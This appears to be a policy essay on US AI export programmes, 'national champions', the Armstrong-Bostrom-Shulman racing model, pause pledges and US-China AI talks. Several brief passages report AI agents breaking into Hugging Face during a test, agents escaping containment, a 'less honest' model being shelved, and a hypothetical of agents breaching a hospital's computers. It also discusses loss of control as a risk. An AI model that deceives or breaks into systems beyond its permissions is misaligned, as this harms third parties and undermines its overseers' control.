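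By the end of June 2026, companies had submitted 78 applications, three times what the department had expected, according to Fogel. On 16 November, the department selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* explains that selection brings government support but no contract, so the list doesn't yet show that anyone abroad wants to buy the packages. From 30 November, groups could also apply for support with a specific foreign deal, without having to offer all five layers.

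A day before the selection, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. It is unclear whether the champions are separate from the consortia. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* uses the export programme's website to describe the champions' benefits, while ITHome describes the list as a further plan.

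Anthropic was reportedly on the list only months after its disputes with the Defense and Commerce Departments, which shows how quickly a company's standing can change.

On the day it selected the consortia, the Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power and on chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirements for those countries if they file reports. An American cloud company that files them can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

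This exemption eases the conflict between selling chips abroad and withholding them, because an American company keeps control of the chips while foreign customers pay to use them. The arrangement is less attractive to a country that wants to own its data centres. The department that decides who needs an export licence also gives priority to applications from the selected consortia.

### The case for seeking a lead

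Advanced AI could help a hostile government develop weapons or run large espionage campaigns, and officials cite both dangers in the chip rule. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best evidence that being first matters. A hostile intelligence service with the same head start could have exploited the flaws it found instead of reporting them.

Selling AI abroad also has a security rationale. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, told The Hill that a country relying on foreign AI might lose access to it in a crisis. Officials also hope that buyers will adopt American rules along with American products. In *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. Such exports could help safety as well as business if customers choose a monitored American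 service over downloadable Chinese weights.

Tedford's argument applies to America's customers too. Canadian programmers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, and a government choosing between an American service and downloadable Chinese weights would have good reason to take that into account.

Supporters also argue that delay is harmful. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Stratfor warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win at both developing and selling competing models. The risk to sales is clearer than the risk to development, because a company can't sell its new model to the public during a month-long review, but its researchers can keep developing the next one.

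The argument most relevant to safety is that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. This is a good argument if the leader uses that time for safety and the policy that creates the lead doesn't make rivals more reckless.

### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to study how competition affects precautions. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

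- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

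If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays, and both teams keep doing it until the gain equals the cost:

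*0.01 × s × e / μ = 0.01 / n, so s = μ / (e × n) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5*

With two teams, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff would double if both agreed on complete safety, but neither can gain by becoming safer alone.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for different conditions:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
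|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity at 1 and μ at 8, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 1.6%, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team seldom beats four others. Less enmity lowers the risk of disaster wherever there is any.

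More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take risks. This doesn't make secrecy a good policy in general, and they acknowledge that it can prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

The model also gives the argument about room for caution a precise form. When all capabilities are known, the leader can add precautions until the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Up to a maximum of 1, this gives

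*leader's safety = lead over the second team / enmity*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If a dominance policy doubles the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 1, the leader's safety is still 0.4. Such a policy therefore makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

The lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, so export controls on China do not widen an American developer's lead if its nearest rival is also American. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and a Chinese company has 0.7. If export controls reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.4, the leader is still only 0.1 ahead. Since Chinese models mostly trail the best American ones by some months, the nearest rival of a leading American developer is probably another American developer.

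### What the model leaves out

The percentages follow from invented values and aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that the race has a single finish and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race. People outside the race don't appear in the model, although they might suffer most from a disaster.

In the model, safety only slows a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety to make their systems work well in the real world. OpenAI's decision to shelve the less honest GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, but developers have less incentive to prevent harms to strangers. The same reader proposed adding a government regulator, which could set a minimum level of safety for every team in its country. That would stop domestic rivals from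 undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't bind foreign ones.

Two papers from early 2025 question racing to a decisive lead. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous, because rivals might go to war to prevent it or the winner might lose control of it. In the racing model's terms, a government that considers loss of control much worse than a rival's success has low enmity and less reason to cut safety. The paper concludes that the two countries would do better to cooperate if each could verify the other's restraint.

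In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if one state seems close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage its data centres or training runs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are fixed, so the leader in their model never faces this threat. A leader that does face it might rush to finish, or hide its progress, and would then have less time for caution than its lead suggests.

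### Ownership and official discretion

A policy of dominance also encourages officials to judge a model by who owns it. Ownership can matter for safety, because American officials can question an American developer more easily than a Chinese one, and a foreign government might demand that a developer build in a hidden weakness. But officials can't tell from ownership whether a model follows instructions or its filters work. The Commerce Department reviews the export packages against national security, foreign policy and the programme's own requirements. The published descriptions don't mention a limit on residual risk, and a consortium can add good cybersecurity to a model that behaves badly.

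Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, warns in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. He wrote in May, when the White House was considering a review of models before release, and compared the idea with China's algorithm registry. Chinese regulators introduced registration as a light requirement but later withheld approval until models met their demands on ideology as well as safety.

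Loesel shares the administration's wish to stay ahead of China, and he objected to the review partly because it would slow American companies. But granting favours gives officials the same kind of leverage as granting approvals. A national champion that depends on federal financing and fast export licences has a reason not to displease the officials who grant them, even if no rule requires it to obey.

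### The debate over pausing and pacing

In February 2026, Anthropic responded to competition by dropping its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the racing model, and Anthropic can reasonably argue that a pause could let a less careful rival take the lead.

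The rule works badly if every developer adopts it. When three companies are within weeks of one another, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous their models are. A promise to pause if the others also pause would avoid this problem but would require coordination.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models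 over safety and security concerns.

Companies can admit evaluators without losing much of their lead, so their support for that step is weak evidence that they would agree to slow down. Competitors that agreed to slow down could also face antitrust claims, and would probably want the government's backing.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected guardrails on AI, writing that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. Twelve days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and signed the White House accord, which covers controls and audits but not the speed of development. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that even voluntary commitments can shape what people consider reasonable conduct, including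 for companies that didn't sign.

Trump also signed an order that day renaming AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents and crediting American innovators with advancing the technological frontier. The public seems less eager to move fast. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

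These events support parts of both cases. Competition did weaken a safety pledge, as critics of racing would expect. But OpenAI paused some training in August and September, so a company can pause some training for weeks without a treaty. Both pauses followed failures to contain its own agents, and neither shows that a company would stop before an accident. Amodei's essay had no clear effect on his company's speed. METR reported in November that progress there was faster than before, although METR's access had begun before the essay appeared.

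### Talks between the United States and China

Trump's first months in office made international cooperation on safety look unlikely. Kevin Frazier wrote in The Regulatory Review that Vice President Vance's 2025 speeches effectively undercut momentum towards a unified international approach. On 23 September 2026, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

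Two days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the new term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The next exchange was due by November.

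Rivals can talk about accidents while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, during the arms race and the space race. An AI channel could be similarly useful if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, because the Chinese government might otherwise mistake the accident for a state attack. Sharing information about incidents also avoids some of the danger in the racing model, where the harm comes from rivals learning who is ahead. But the announced arrangement does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

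### Are both countries running the same race?

China's government also wants to lead in AI, and its State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focused on adoption, with a target of more than 70% by 2027 for applications such as AI agents and new smart devices. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies, and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation.

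Li's warning suits a country that wants access to foreign technology, and Kratsios's objection to new international bodies suits a country that is ahead. Neither statement is much evidence of what either government would do if their positions were reversed.

China and the United States are competing for customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, reports that Huawei has expanded in Europe and Latin America, and that Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. Both governments also try to deny each other technology, although China's draft export rules would allow the publication of model weights that an American policy of denial would try to keep from rivals.

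It is less clear that the United States and China are both racing to be first to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was in such a race, and that American rhetoric about one could help to start it. China's adoption targets fit his view, because a government interested mainly in a decisive breakthrough would have less reason to set targets for the use of smart devices. But the targets aren't conclusive, because China might keep a superintelligence project secret, or Chinese companies might pursue superintelligence without an official plan, and wide use of AI would help to pay for either.

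This uncertainty matters because the two contests call for different policies. Two countries can both gain from selling AI, and a customer who buys from China this year may buy from the United States next year. A single decisive breakthrough would leave much less to share, so each government would have more reason to cut back on safety or sabotage the other. American officials will take unjustified risks if they treat a contest for customers as a race for a decisive weapon, but they could permanently lose their lead if they make the opposite mistake.

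Chinese and Western specialists can at least agree on some practical steps. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi led the World Internet Conference programme that produced a report on frontier AI in November 2026, with contributors from Huawei, Tencent and the European group SaferAI. The report recommends comparable safety tests, shared ways to verify commitments, and joint responses to incidents. It doesn't represent any government's position, and it leaves out military AI, where verification would matter most and each side has the most to hide.
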